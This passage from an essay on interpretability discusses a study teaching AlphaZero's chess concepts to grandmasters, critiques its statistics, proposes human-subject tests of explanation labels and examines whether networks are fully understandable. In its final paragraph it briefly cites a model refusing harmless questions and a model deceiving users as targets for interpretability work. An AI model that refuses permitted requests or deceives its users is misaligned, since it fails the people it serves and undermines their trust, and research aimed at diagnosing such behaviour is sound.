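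Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. In phase 1 they solved four puzzles per concept. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and in phase 3 they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples.

| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
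|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% after. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster brought a bishop out to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and others "not natural".

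Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It tested only four grandmasters, and the puzzles in phase 3 may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Comparing the concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games would help to rule this out. The researchers made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters.

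The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which puts the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the changes are whole numbers, with eight gains, three ties and two losses. By the usual formula, any such set of changes with that average has a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

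If the improvement is real, the grandmasters passed something close to de Regt's test, since they recognised consequences of a concept in new positions without doing AlphaZero's calculations. They did this even though nobody could put the concept into words. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic goals, but admit that it isn't clear what its examples have in common. A field can still pass on such a concept by sharing the puzzles, as chess players have long done to teach tactics. But without a description, the concept would be hard to criticise or combine with others. The new words that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose might help with this.

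### Testing people as well as labels

Explanation scores measure whether a language model can use a label. The grandmaster study suggests how to find out whether people can.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats people's ability to control something or predict what it will do as a sign of how well they understand it. Kim and colleagues arrive at similar tests. If people want to learn one of a model's concepts, such as its concept of a good answer, the test is whether they can predict how the model will classify new examples. If they want to improve the model, the test is whether their changes have the desired effect. Kim and colleagues concede that this second test may only measure whether the model improved, which people can sometimes achieve without understanding anything.

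To test a database of labels, researchers could randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would get the machine's labels, the second would get equally fluent labels that belong to other features, and the third would get the tools and the same amount of time to run their own experiments. Everyone would then predict how suppressing certain features would change the model's behavior, and try to repair a fault in the model. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the content of the labels helps, and comparing the first and third would show what people gain or lose by not doing the experiments themselves.

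Participants could also rate their own understanding before the test. If the group with labels were more confident than the third group but no more accurate, that would be direct evidence of an illusion of depth. A later test on a different network, without labels, would measure whether participants had acquired a skill.

Such studies are expensive and hard to repeat exactly, especially when the explanation is a conversation that goes differently each time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for quick feedback during development. This is sensible for improving a method, but it can't settle whether people understand. When language models replaced people in scoring explanations, the resulting labels suited the scoring model.

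### Is every network understandable?

All of these proposals assume that people can understand what is going on in a network, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption explicitly. A network may use concepts that people don't have. People can learn some of these with effort or a good explanation, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate into human terms. If a network's behaviour depends heavily on alien concepts, interpretability cannot succeed.

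Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture about how much people can understand. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain class of explanatory complexity. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, good explanations and memory aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments that the principle is true, and they leave the class and the meaning of "most" for others to define. Without those definitions nobody can test the principle, and it would be trivial if the class contained only what people can understand.

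They compare the principle to the result that any universal computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any sufficiently capable explainer can likewise understand any other. But simulation is the wrong model for understanding, because a person with enough paper and time could work through every multiplication in a language model and get its exact output without learning any more about why it gave that answer. In de Regt's account, scientists who understand a theory can see its consequences without such calculations.

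People could also understand every concept in a network without understanding the network as a whole. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for one token. Reading their descriptions at a minute each would take a person more than two working years, and the reader would still have to fit them together. People would need a shorter, higher-level account, and the principle would have to guarantee that one exists.

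The chess evidence is mixed. The grandmasters' results suggest that people can learn at least some concepts that don't appear in human games. But Schut and colleagues discarded most of their candidates before any person saw them, so the results can't show how common such concepts are. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may drop human concepts that are no longer needed to choose a move.

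Ayonrinde has separately proposed teaching people the concepts that machines use, and the grandmaster study is a small trial of that idea. The principle matters for such teaching because it implies that anything worth learning has a good enough explanation. It doesn't imply that anyone will find that explanation, or that people will take the time to learn it once an agent has written it down.

But people may not need to understand everything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as biologists can study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules. It proposes judging each division by how well it helps people explain, predict and change the network for a given purpose. Someone who wants to know why a model refuses harmless questions about explosives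 may need to understand only a few features, while making sure that the model never deceives its users would require understanding far more of the network.
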